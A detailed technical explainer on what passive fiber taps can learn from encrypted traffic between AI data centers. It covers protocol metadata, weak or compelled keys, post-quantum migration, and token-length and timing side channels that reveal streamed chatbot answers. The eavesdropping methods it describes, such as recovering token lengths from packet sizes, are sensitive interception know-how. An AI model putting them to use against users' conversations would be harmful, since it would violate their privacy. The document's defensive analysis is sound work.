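TLS cuts a file into records of up to 16,384 bytes. Each record starts with an unencrypted five-byte header that gives a type, a version number and a length. The type and version are the same in every encrypted record, so the header reveals only the record's length.

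If the 1,000 bytes travel as one record, TLS adds the five-byte header, one encrypted byte that gives the record's true type, and a 16-byte check value. The frame grows to 1,076 bytes. The tap can read the first 59 bytes, which are the Ethernet, IP, TCP and record headers. The next 1,001 are ciphertext and the last 16 are the check value.

TLS does not hide the length of the data unless the sender pads it. A watcher can add up the record lengths, subtract 17 bytes for each record and get the exact number of bytes the program sent. TCP's sequence numbers are also readable and count bytes, so the watcher can work out the total even if the tap misses some packets.

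### QUIC

QUIC is a newer protocol that does the work of both TCP and TLS and hides slightly more than they do. Web browsers use it widely. *Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol* (Kühlewind and Trammell, 2022) describes it from a network operator's position, which a tapper shares. Once the connection is running, each packet shows the two internet addresses, the port numbers, a byte of flags and usually a connection ID. QUIC encrypts the packet number, so a tap that misses packets cannot use it to work out how many it missed, but the tap can still measure every packet it records.

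One of the flags is the spin bit. If the two computers use it, an observer can time a round trip between them, which gives a rough upper limit on the distance between them.

A tap can read the ClientHello and the server name at the start of a QUIC connection, as it can with TLS over TCP. QUIC encrypts even the first packets, but anyone can compute the key from a constant in the published standard and a connection ID in the packet. The two computers derive the key for the rest of the handshake from a key exchange that the tap cannot reproduce.

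### What Encrypted Client Hello changes

*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide the server name. A hosting provider publishes a public key, normally in the domain name system (DNS), where computers look up internet addresses. The client encrypts its real ClientHello with that key and puts it inside an outer ClientHello that names only the provider. Someone tapping the line can see a connection to the provider but cannot read which of the provider's sites the client wanted.

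The protection depends on how many sites share the provider's servers and look the same from outside. A customer of a small AI service behind a large shared provider gains some protection if the customer's computer also encrypts its DNS lookups. The engineer gains almost none, because both servers belong to one company, their IP addresses are still readable, and public registries usually list a large company's address blocks under its name.

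### IPsec: the addresses of two gateways

IPsec in tunnel mode encrypts the whole IP packet, including its addresses. A gateway at one site encrypts each packet and puts the result in a new packet addressed to the gateway at the other site. IPsec's transport mode keeps the original IP header, so the original addresses stay readable.

The gateways usually agree on keys using the IKEv2 protocol. They carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange and then prove their identities with certificates or a shared secret. This creates a security association, a set of keys and settings for traffic in one direction.

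Kent (2005), in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, gives the packet format field by field. With AES in its common GCM mode, the engineer's packet becomes:

- 14 bytes of Ethernet header and 20 bytes of new IP header, both readable
- 4 bytes that identify the security association and 4 bytes of sequence number, both readable
- 8 readable bytes that the cipher needs as a starting value
- 1,044 bytes of ciphertext, made up of the original 1,040-byte packet, 2 bytes of padding and 2 bytes that describe the padding and the contents
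- 16 bytes of check value

The total is 1,110 bytes. The padding only rounds the length up to a multiple of four, so anyone monitoring the tap can work out that the original packet was between 1,039 and 1,042 bytes long.

Huawei's *IP Packet Format* shows a captured packet whose readable part is mainly the gateway addresses 48.1.1.2 and 49.1.1.2, the identifier of the security association, and the sequence number 6, which means that this is the sixth packet since the gateways set up the association.

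The sequence number rises by one with each packet, so an observer who records two packets an hour apart can work out how many passed in between. An ordinary counter runs out after about 4.3 billion packets, which takes less than nine minutes on a full 100-gigabit link carrying 1,500-byte packets. Fast gateways therefore use a counter with twice as many bits but send only the lower half.

All the traffic in one security association looks alike, so a busy tunnel can hide one file among many. Kent notes that this works only if enough traffic flows between the gateways. A gigabyte sent through an otherwise idle tunnel is as conspicuous as it would be under TLS.

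### MACsec: two ports on one link

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between two devices, typically routers at the two ends of a fiber. Both devices start with the same long-term key. According to Cisco's *Configuring MACsec Encryption*, an administrator can enter this key on both devices, or the devices can derive it after authenticating each other, for example with certificates. According to *802.1AE*, IEEE's summary of the standard, the devices then elect one of them as key server, which distributes the session key used to encrypt the frames.

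The key server encrypts the session key with a key derived from the long-term key, then sends it. If an administrator entered the long-term key by hand, the link has no forward secrecy, so anyone who recorded the link's traffic and later stole that key could recover every session key sent under it.

*MACsec Test Vectors* (Seaman, 2011) lists sample frames byte by byte. MACsec leaves the two hardware addresses (12 bytes in total) readable and adds a tag of up to 16 bytes after them. Nokia's *MACsec 802.1AE header* explains the tag's fields, which include a packet number and, optionally, an identifier for the sender's channel. Everything after the tag is ciphertext except a 16-byte check value at the end. The engineer's frame grows to 1,086 bytes, of which 1,042 are ciphertext.

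MACsec also encrypts the internet addresses. Someone tapping the link can read only the hardware addresses of two ports, and the first half of each normally identifies the port's manufacturer. These addresses don't identify the servers that are communicating, or even show whether the frame contains an IP packet.

MACsec leaves a frame's length visible. It also leaves the gaps between frames visible, because Ethernet fills idle time with a recognisable pattern that MACsec does not encrypt. Seaman (2019) wrote in *MACsec Privacy* that an observer could use hardware addresses, frame lengths, timing and bandwidth to fingerprint users and their activities. IEEE published an optional addition to MACsec in 2023 to protect against this.

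Administrators also have to check that MACsec and IPsec are encrypting, because a link can run either one correctly and still carry plaintext. MACsec can be set to protect only integrity, as in some of Seaman's 2011 examples, which leaves the original data readable between the tag and the check value. Another MACsec setting, the confidentiality offset, can leave the first part of each frame's data readable; Google requires an offset of zero on its customers' links. Similarly, Kent's IPsec standard requires every implementation to support a mode that authenticates packets without encrypting them.

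### Encryption of the optical signal

Long-distance carriers commonly pack traffic into the frames of the optical transport network (OTN), a set of standards for sending many kinds of data over fiber. These frames have a fixed size and leave at a fixed rate, so the equipment fills the space if the customer sends nothing.

According to Electronic Design's *Securing the Optical Layer with OTN Encryption*, OTN encryption covers the payload of OTN frames, whatever traffic they carry. The payload contains the customer's Ethernet frames and the idle time between them. A tap therefore records a steady stream of ciphertext that doesn't reveal where one Ethernet frame ends and the next begins, or whether the engineer has sent a file.

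The check value goes into spare bytes that the optical frame already has, so the engineer's frame stays at 1,054 bytes. Adva Network Security's *Can you afford to operate your optical network without Layer 1 encryption* (2024) presents this as an advantage over IPsec and MACsec and says the delay is a matter of nanoseconds. Adva sells Layer 1 encryption equipment, but the point about overhead follows from the frame format.

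Optical encryption leaves a few fields readable. ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024) describes a scheme for a newer member of the OTN family that encrypts the payload area but not the alignment marks or the management overhead. In OTN generally, that overhead can include labels for the equipment at the two ends. A tapper can also see the signal's capacity and notice when the company starts using another wavelength.

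Key agreement in optical encryption depends more on the manufacturer than in the other methods. Adva describes equipment that exchanges keys over an auxiliary channel in the OTN signal, so the tap records that exchange too. Recording it is harmless if the exchange is sound, for the same reason that a readable Diffie–Hellman exchange is harmless in TLS.

### The four methods compared

The table applies when the tap is on the encrypted stretch of fiber, no other encryption method is in use, and the sender does not add padding to disguise lengths.

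| Method | What a passive tap can read | Frame with 1,000 bytes of file | Lengths and gaps | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 1,054 bytes | Visible | Visible |
| TLS 1.3 | Hardware addresses, both servers' internet addresses, TCP sequence numbers, server name unless the client encrypts it | 1,076 bytes | Visible for each connection | Visible for each connection |
| QUIC | Hardware and internet addresses, usually a connection ID, server name unless the client encrypts it | About 1,080 bytes | Visible for each connection | Visible for each connection |
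| IPsec tunnel | Hardware addresses, the gateways' internet addresses, association identifier, sequence number | 1,110 bytes | Visible for the tunnel | Visible for the tunnel |
| MACsec | Hardware addresses of two ports, packet number, sometimes a channel identifier | 1,086 bytes | Visible for the link | Visible for the link |
| Optical (OTN) | Alignment marks and management overhead | 1,054 bytes | Hidden | Hidden, apart from the signal's capacity |

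All four methods hide a file's contents from a tap. TLS hides the least about the traffic, followed by IPsec, MACsec and optical encryption, which hides the most. But the methods that hide more tend to cover less of the route.

### Where the encryption ends

MACsec protects traffic hop by hop. It encrypts the internet address, so each router has to decrypt the frame, read the address and encrypt the packet again for the next link. If the route from the data center to the landing station passes through two carrier routers, every cable on the way can carry ciphertext, but both routers hold the packet in readable form. An interceptor can therefore read the packet by copying it inside the exchange, but not by putting a splitter on the street fiber.

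TLS, by contrast, encrypts data end to end. IPsec in tunnel mode prevents routers between the two gateways from reading the original packet, but the packet is readable on the company's own network between each gateway and the server behind it. Whether this exposure matters depends on who else has physical access to the building that houses that network.

A MACsec hop can span a long distance. A company with dark fiber or a leased wavelength between its sites can put its own MACsec devices at the ends, because the equipment in between can forward the frames without reading them. In 2017, IEEE added specifications for encryption devices that work across a carrier's Ethernet network. These devices leave the information the carrier needs to deliver the frame readable and keep the rest encrypted between customer sites.

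Optical encryption varies in the same way. Long routes need regenerators to clean up weakened signals, and ITU-T's design lets them do this without decrypting the payload. But a carrier's switch that takes the signal apart to sort its contents has to remove any encryption on that signal. Electronic Design describes OTN encryption as end-to-end "within optical transport networks", and those networks may belong to a carrier.

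A connection to a cloud provider can be called "encrypted" even when only part of the route is. On a direct line to Google, MACsec runs between the customer's router and Google's. When the customer connects through a carrier, MACsec runs between the carrier's router and Google's, according to Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview*. The customer has to ask the carrier about encryption on the rest of the route. A customer who only turns on MACsec could be sending readable packets through the carrier's building.

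Microsoft offers MACsec only on direct connections because MACsec encrypts everything on a physical link with a key that belongs to one party, and a carrier's link may serve several parties.

### When the carrier holds the key

A carrier can truthfully advertise an encrypted wavelength as AES-256 while running the encryption on its own equipment at both ends. This protects the customer from someone who taps the fiber at a manhole and from other companies that handle the fiber along the way, but not from the carrier, whose equipment receives the data unencrypted and holds the keys.

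Encryption applied by the carrier does not protect against a government that can order the carrier to remove it, as the Swiss government can, however strong the cipher is.

Letting the customer choose the key gives only limited protection if the carrier owns the encryption box, because the data enters the box in readable form and the carrier controls its software. The customer would have to trust that nobody had configured the box to copy the data or disclose the key. To keep the carrier from reading the data, the customer has to encrypt it on its own machine before handing it over, even if the carrier then adds another layer of encryption.

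### Using several layers

A company can use several of these methods at once. Google Cloud recommends adding IPsec and TLS to MACsec. With all three, the engineer's 1,000 bytes would travel in a frame of 1,162 bytes, about 10 per cent larger than without encryption, though the percentage would be smaller for a larger packet.

The outermost layer determines what a tap reveals, and each layer that fails exposes only the next one in. With the MACsec key, the host state would see IPsec packets and the addresses of the two gateways. With the IPsec key as well, it would see the servers' addresses, the server name and the sizes of the TLS records. To read the file, it would also need the TLS session key.

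The layers also cover different traffic. MACsec encrypts everything on the link, including, Microsoft notes, the messages routers exchange to find routes. IPsec protects only the traffic that the company's rules select, so a mistaken rule can leave some traffic outside the tunnel. TLS protects only traffic from programs that use it. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh report that, besides PSP, Google uses TLS for connections with users and IPsec between sites where it has to work with other companies' equipment.

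The layers fail independently only if they use separate keys on separate machines. An attacker who takes control of a router that handles both MACsec and IPsec can get past both. So can one who compromises an administrator account that can read all the keys, or who exploits a faulty random-number generator that every device uses. Adding a third layer to the same router provides less protection than running TLS on the servers.

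### Three links between two data centers

Suppose the engineer's company has one data center in the host state and another abroad, and copies files between them with a program that does not use TLS. The traffic passes through a carrier's exchange in the host state.

In the first arrangement, the company leases an encrypted wavelength from the carrier, which manages the keys. The host state orders the carrier to deliver a readable copy and gets the whole file, the addresses of both servers and the time of the transfer. Someone who tapped the street fiber without the carrier's help would get only optical ciphertext.

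In the second arrangement, the company's router runs MACsec to a carrier router in the exchange, and the carrier runs MACsec from there toward the other site. The host state can get frame lengths, timing and hardware addresses from the street fiber, but it can get the whole file from the exchange. If the company switched its program to TLS, traffic copied at the exchange would reveal the servers' addresses, probably the server name and the exact size of the transfer, but none of the file's contents. The company could make this change without the carrier's agreement or any new equipment on the line.

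In the third case, the company puts IPsec gateways inside both data centers. The gateways generate the keys themselves, and all traffic between the sites must pass through them. The carrier's routers forward the packets as usual. Wherever the host state copies the packets, it gets the addresses of the two gateways, the packet count, and the size and time of each packet. If the company can lease dark fiber for the whole route, it can add its own optical encryption at both ends. The host state then learns little more than the signal's capacity and any labels in the overhead.

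In the third arrangement, if the company encrypts all traffic between its sites with sound keys that exist only at those sites, a passive tap gets none of the content, even if the host state controls every carrier building in between. Keys are sound if they are unpredictable and nobody can compute them from the recorded key exchange, now or later.

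## Recorded ciphertext, weak keys and the move to post-quantum encryption

A passive tap records the key exchange along with the ciphertext. If anyone later computes the key from that exchange, or gets it another way, the recording becomes readable. Changing the encryption on future traffic does not protect what has already been recorded.

### One prime for millions of servers

In the small Diffie–Hellman example, both machines openly agreed on 23 and 5. Real systems replace the 23 with a much longer prime, which for years was usually 1,024 bits, or about 308 digits. Many servers used the same few primes, because the IPsec key-exchange standards listed them or because the Apache web server came with one built in. Cryptographers generally considered this safe, since each session still had its own secrets and a prime that an operator chose badly could be weaker than a published one.

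*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) showed how much sharing the same numbers helps an eavesdropper. With numbers as small as 23 and 5, the eavesdropper can list the remainders when 5¹ through 5²² are divided by 23. Looking up 17 gives the first machine's secret, 7, and looking up 10 gives the second machine's secret, 3. The eavesdropper can then use the same list to decrypt every other session that uses 23 and 5.

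Such a list would be too large to store for a 1,024-bit prime, but nearly all the work in the number field sieve, the fastest published method, also depends only on the prime. An attacker does this precomputation once and then needs only a much shorter calculation for each session.

The team tested this on a 512-bit prime, a size left over from American export limits of the 1990s. The precomputation took about a week, after which breaking each session took about a minute. Few connections normally used such short primes, but an attacker who could alter traffic could make some browsers and servers use them. The team named this attack Logjam.

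An eavesdropper who has done the precomputation for a 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime can decrypt recorded connections that use it, without interfering with them. Adrian and colleagues estimated that this precomputation would take one processor core 45 million years. They thought that special hardware costing a few hundred million dollars, which a large intelligence agency could afford, could complete it for one prime a year. Precomputation for one widely shared prime would expose connections to 66 per cent of IPsec VPN servers and 26 per cent of servers for SSH, a protocol for remote logins. Doing the same for a second prime would expose connections to 18 per cent of the million most popular websites that used encryption.

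The VPN figure came from scanning a sample of internet addresses and recording which prime each gateway preferred. Fewer than half of the gateways that replied would negotiate with an unknown client, so the figure is a rough guide to how gateways were set up. It does not measure how much VPN traffic an agency could read.

### The leaked documents on VPN decryption

In December 2014 the German magazine Der Spiegel published NSA documents on decrypting VPNs. According to the magazine, the agency was handling about 1,000 decryption requests an hour in late 2009. It expected 100,000 an hour by the end of 2011 and aimed to complete at least a fifth of them.

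Adrian and colleagues compared the design in these documents with their own attack. The NSA's system needed both sides of the recorded key exchange and the password-like secret that some gateways share. It sent the exchange to high-performance computers, which returned a key. The shared secret alone would not have been enough, because the session key also depends on the Diffie–Hellman result. An agency that had hacked the gateway and copied its session keys would not have needed the computers.

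The match is good, but the attack would require a great deal of computation. Adrian and colleagues estimated that each session would take 30 days on one core, even after the precomputation. At that speed, 20,000 sessions an hour would occupy about 14 million cores. The NSA would have needed faster methods or special hardware, unless it obtained many of the keys in other ways. The team said only that the documents were consistent with a break of 1,024-bit Diffie–Hellman.

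Most software has since dropped these primes. Browsers first rejected the shortest ones and later stopped using this form of Diffie–Hellman. TLS 1.3 allows no primes shorter than 2,048 bits, and the team estimated that precomputation at that length would be about a billion times harder. The IPsec standards have advised against the shared 1,024-bit prime since 2017, although old gateways may still accept it. These changes do not protect VPN traffic that an agency recorded in 2010 and kept.

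Most connections moved to elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, which replaces the large prime with points on a curve and works with much shorter numbers. The web settled mainly on two curves, P-256 and Curve25519 (called X25519 when used for key exchange), so the security of most traffic again depends on a few published constants.

### Predictable random numbers in Juniper firewalls

Keys can also fail because the machine that makes them does not generate its secrets at random. In December 2015 the American equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls, which many organisations used as VPN gateways.

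*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) reconstructed what had happened. Juniper's firewalls produced random numbers with Dual EC, a generator that came from the NSA. Dual EC depends on a public constant, and whoever chose that constant may know a matching secret that makes the output predictable. Juniper had picked its own constant and meant to pass the output through a second generator, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's constant.

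Each firewall sent some of its random output unencrypted when it set up a VPN connection, as the IPsec standards require. Anyone who recorded this output and knew the secret behind the new constant could predict the firewall's Diffie–Hellman secret and decrypt the session. The intruder could do this with a passive tap anywhere along the route, without returning to the firewall. The substituted constant stayed in the software for more than three years.

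In 2021 Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation, that hackers linked to the Chinese government had made the change. Nobody has shown publicly what traffic the hackers decrypted, if any. The customers' AES encryption worked correctly, and they could not have told from their traffic that their keys were predictable.

### Orders to hand over keys

A government that cannot compute a key may be able to demand it. Under Part III of Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the authorities can require a person to decrypt material or, in special circumstances, to hand over the key. A person who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or up to five in a national-security case, and the notice can require the recipient to keep it secret.

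The best-known American case involved Lavabit, an email service that Snowden used. In 2013 the FBI obtained a warrant for the private key that protected all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users, although it was investigating only one account. The owner, Ladar Levison, at first supplied the key as 11 pages of tiny print. After a judge fined him $5,000 a day, he handed over a usable copy, then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because Levison had not raised his objections in time.

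A state that obtains a link's long-term key by order can decrypt all its earlier recordings of that link, unless the link has forward secrecy. A MACsec link whose administrators typed in the long-term key does not have it. An AI company can limit the risk by keeping such keys out of the host state's reach, but a MACsec link needs the key at both ends, and one end is in the host state.

### How long an agency may keep ciphertext

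The NSA's Section 702 rules, in the version leaked in 2013, normally let the agency keep communications for up to five years. It could keep encrypted communications, including some that involved Americans, for as long as they were useful in code-breaking. In 2014 Congress set a general five-year limit on how long intelligence agencies may keep communications they collect without a court order, but exempted those that are encrypted or appear to have a secret meaning.

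Encrypted traffic was fairly unusual when Congress and the NSA wrote these exceptions. TLS now covers most of the web, so a literal reading would exempt most tapped traffic from storage limits. The exceptions permit long storage but are not evidence that the NSA stores everything. Under Section 702, traffic must first match a selector, though Executive Order 12333 has no such requirement. Swiss law is stricter on storage, since its 18-month limit on content has no published exception for ciphertext.

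### The rule of three periods

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agency gave no examples, but its own retention rules allow the same practice.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether this matters. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to move to a stronger cipher, and z the years until an adversary can break the present one. The data is at risk if

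x + y > z.

The migration time counts because vulnerable traffic keeps flowing until the move is complete, and the last of it must stay secret for another x years.

The weights of a leading AI model lose much of their value once better models appear, so x might be two years. A user who tells a chatbot about an illness, a crime or a sexual preference may want that to stay private for life, so x might be 40 years. The table assumes that migration takes two years.

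| Data | x + y | Cipher breaks in 10 years | Cipher breaks in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 + 2 = 4 | Safe | At risk |
| Conversations | 40 + 2 = 42 | At risk | At risk |

If the company could migrate overnight, the weights would be safe in both cases. The conversations already recorded would still be at risk, because 40 is more than 10 even with no migration time added. Faster migration can therefore protect the weights completely, but it can only limit how many conversations an adversary collects.

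Planned migration dates vary. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they would move their own systems in the first half of 2027, critical systems first (Anthropic, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2029 as Google's target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, wants the highest-priority systems migrated by the end of 2030.

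The rule uses a single date for the break, but the first attacks on a cipher usually take a lot of computing. An agency that can open only a few sessions a month will choose the most valuable. A recorded transfer of weights may be one session or a few, whereas a million users' conversations involve at least a million key exchanges. Weights and the conversations of selected people could therefore be in more danger in the early years after a break than the rule suggests.

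Storage limits do little to protect the conversations from being recorded. A billion text conversations at 10 kilobytes each fill 10 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link running at full capacity carries in a little over two hours.

### Post-quantum key exchange in TLS, IPsec and MACsec

A large enough quantum computer would break both the older and the elliptic-curve form of Diffie–Hellman. Their replacement, ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024, is based on a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One machine sends a public key, the other uses it to encrypt a random secret, and the first decrypts the secret with its private key. No publicly known method can efficiently recover the secret without that private key, even on a quantum computer.

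Most systems now combine the old key exchange with the new one. In the hybrid X25519MLKEM768, the two machines run an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange and derive the session key from both results. An eavesdropper has to break both exchanges to read the recorded traffic.

TLS is the furthest ahead in the move to post-quantum encryption. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Browsers and large web services can switch through automatic updates. But the figure is a poor guide to whether a company's internal file transfers are protected, because the programs at both ends have to support hybrid key exchange.

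IPsec has the necessary standards, but support for them depends more on the equipment. An ML-KEM public key is commonly 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for X25519, and can make the first message too large for one packet. A 2023 standard therefore lets gateways begin with an ordinary exchange and add others before they agree on the final key. Under a 2020 standard, administrators can instead install an extra secret at both gateways in advance. A recording then stays unreadable without that secret, even if someone breaks the Diffie–Hellman exchange.

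MACsec has no public-key exchange of its own. If administrators install a long random key at both ends, an eavesdropper has only AES to attack, and quantum computers are not expected to make breaking AES with 256-bit keys practical. If the devices instead derive their key by authenticating with certificates, they normally do so over TLS, and the link is only as secure as that TLS exchange.

### The lattice results of November 2026

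On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results directly relevant to ML-KEM. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices, the type used in ML-KEM and in ML-DSA, its counterpart for digital signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Several of its members had received the results two weeks earlier.

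The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed. If n measures the size of each structured block, the number of steps grows roughly as

n^(c log n),

where c depends on the number of blocks. With c set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. An attack whose cost grew as 2ⁿ would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

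These figures illustrate growth, not the amount of computation needed to attack ML-KEM. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version, and called the scale "galactic". Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. ML-KEM also keeps n at 256 and adds blocks to reach higher security levels, so the slow growth in n does not directly weaken the larger versions.

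Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for using unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give an attacker less to exploit.

CIRG nevertheless expects the new attack to improve, though it is unclear whether it would ever become more efficient than older attacks. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption at the highest security level each application can support. It also encouraged hybrids and asked NIST to standardise systems based on different mathematics. Anthropic was more guarded about the long term and said the results lowered its confidence in structured lattices. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and that organisations should move to them faster.

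A recent attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, shows why hybrids are useful. An Anthropic researcher developed the attack while working with the company's Mythos Preview model, and Anthropic shared it with HAWK's designers in June. HAWK had not yet become a standard, but a system that relied on HAWK alone would have had to replace it.

### The unpublished weaknesses in current cryptography

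Two days after the lattice results, the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other agencies, it added that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research, but declined to say which algorithms it affected.

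On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics "and have always existed", so they could apply to recordings made years ago and cannot be repaired by updating one product. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

Outsiders have tried to identify the algorithms from the NSA's advice, which tells operators to look for several methods, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than expected. Because the agencies did not mention progress in building quantum computers, he also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

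Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or long RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an omitted algorithm is not necessarily weak.

Other evidence favours Valsorda's reading, at least for P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Such a short deadline disrupts websites, so Google is unlikely to have set it without a reason. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) also quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. Cryptographers call a system broken if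 any attack on it needs less computation than expected, even if the attack is still impractical.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness for a decade. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list and advised suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves against spending much to do so. If Wang is right, the United States and its allies could already have decrypted selected recordings. But the NSA gave quantum computing as its reason at the time, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. Neither statement rules out Wang's suspicion, because an agency with a secret method would have a motive to say the same.

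The amount of computation an attack needs matters as much as the choice of curve. If most of the computation depends only on the curve, an agency could do it once and then decrypt many sessions with little extra work, as with the shared 1,024-bit primes. If each session needs the full computation, only a few targets are worth attacking. int08h raises the question of which is true, and nothing published so far answers it.

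### What changes for a link encrypted today

The lattice results affect the ML-KEM part of the key exchange, while the unpublished results affect the part that uses older methods, probably elliptic curves.

| How the link gets its keys | Prospects for a recording made today |
|---|---|
| TLS or IPsec with a 256-bit curve alone | May become readable sooner than expected, at an unknown cost |
| TLS or IPsec with a hybrid of a curve and ML-KEM | Unreadable unless both parts fail; the known lattice attack is far too expensive |
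| MACsec with a long random key installed by hand | Unaffected by either finding, but readable to anyone who obtains the key |
| Encryption run by the carrier | Readable to the host state if it orders the carrier to help |

The most urgent links for an AI company are those in the first row. The hybrid remains a good choice even though its curve may be one of the weak ones, because ML-KEM protects the session by itself. Google recommends X25519MLKEM768 in the same announcement in which it withdraws trust from P-256, and the NSA, which had long resisted hybrids, now accepts them. If the curve is weak, however, a later failure of ML-KEM would leave the session unprotected.

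Encrypting traffic with both IPsec and TLS adds less protection than it seems to if both layers use the same elliptic curve for key exchange, because an attack on that curve opens both. Adding ML-KEM to one layer, or installing a random secret in the IPsec gateways, protects the company more than adding a third layer that depends on the same mathematics. A server that still accepts the old key exchange for compatibility will use it whenever the other machine does not support the hybrid exchange, which combines the curve with ML-KEM, so the company has to check which method its connections use.

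## What encrypted chatbot and agent traffic reveals

An interceptor can see the size and timing of encrypted chatbot messages without breaking the keys. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is a short word or part of a longer one. Most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS does not hide lengths, so the size of each message follows the length of the text inside it, and the gaps between messages follow the speed of the model.

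### One answer as a series of packets

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024) shows the leak in recorded traffic. Cloudflare, an American network company that also hosts AI models, asked one of them about Portugal. The first packet of the answer was 95 bytes long and carried "Port", and the second was 93 bytes long and carried "ug". Each packet therefore had 91 bytes of packaging. An eavesdropper can learn that number by using the service as an ordinary customer, then subtract it from the size of each packet in someone else's answer to get the length of the text inside.

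The table continues with words from Cloudflare's example, assuming that the packaging stays at 91 bytes. The space before a word counts as part of the token. The last column shows what changed when Cloudflare began padding each message with a random number of meaningless characters.

| Token | Characters | Packet without padding | Characters plus padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| " is" | 3 | 94 bytes | 13 |
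| " a" | 2 | 93 bytes | 31 |
| " southern" | 9 | 100 bytes | 11 |
| " European" | 9 | 100 bytes | 17 |
| " country" | 8 | 99 bytes | 23 |

The eavesdropper recovers the sequence 3, 2, 9, 9, 8 if the messages are not padded. After padding is added, the shortest word is in the longest message, and one of the longest words is in the shortest message.

The gaps between packets can also reveal information. Some services save time by guessing several tokens at once and then checking the guesses. The server sends correct guesses together, so easy passages arrive in bigger bursts than difficult ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, counted the tokens in each burst from the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. Using only these counts, and not the tokens' lengths, they picked the right one of ten medical topics 73 per cent of the time. The same method was right 11 per cent of the time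 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, about what chance would give.

### From token lengths to sentences

Many possible sentences fit the same list of lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ____ and a ____", where the first blank is a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun. English has nearly 800,000 ways to fill the blanks.

To narrow down which text fit a series of token lengths, researchers trained a language model on about 570,000 conversations with GPT-4. The model learned chatbots' stock phrases, which are especially common at the start of an answer. A second model reconstructed each later sentence, using the guess for the previous sentence as context.

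In a test on 10,000 answers, the attack identified the topic of the first sentence in 54.5 per cent of cases and came close to its wording in 29 per cent. People usually quote these figures, but for whole answers the attack identified the topic in 38 per cent of cases and reproduced the text exactly in 0.27 per cent.

Weiss and colleagues also set a generous standard for whether a guess captured the topic. They counted a guess about alcohol's effect on sleep patterns as a success when the actual sentence was about its effect on liver function. That guess would have misled an agency trying to learn what illness a person had.

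The team computed the token lengths for these results from the text. On traffic captured from OpenAI's and Microsoft's services, the success rate for first sentences ranged from 18 to 53 per cent. It was lowest on OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs. When the team trained its model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers, success on the 10,000-answer test fell to 5 per cent. Cloudflare repeated the attack and found that accuracy varied greatly across prompts and models. It also pointed out that the eavesdropper cannot check a guess, so a fluent reconstruction may be entirely wrong.

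### Detecting one topic across 28 models

It is easier to tell whether a conversation is about one chosen topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tried this on 28 commercially available models, using the legality of money laundering as the topic. They sent each model 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", 100 times each. For comparison, they also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each.

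The researchers recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages on the machines that had sent the questions. They then trained programs called classifiers to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest. In each trial they held 20 of the 100 versions out of training and used them for testing, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising wording it had already seen.

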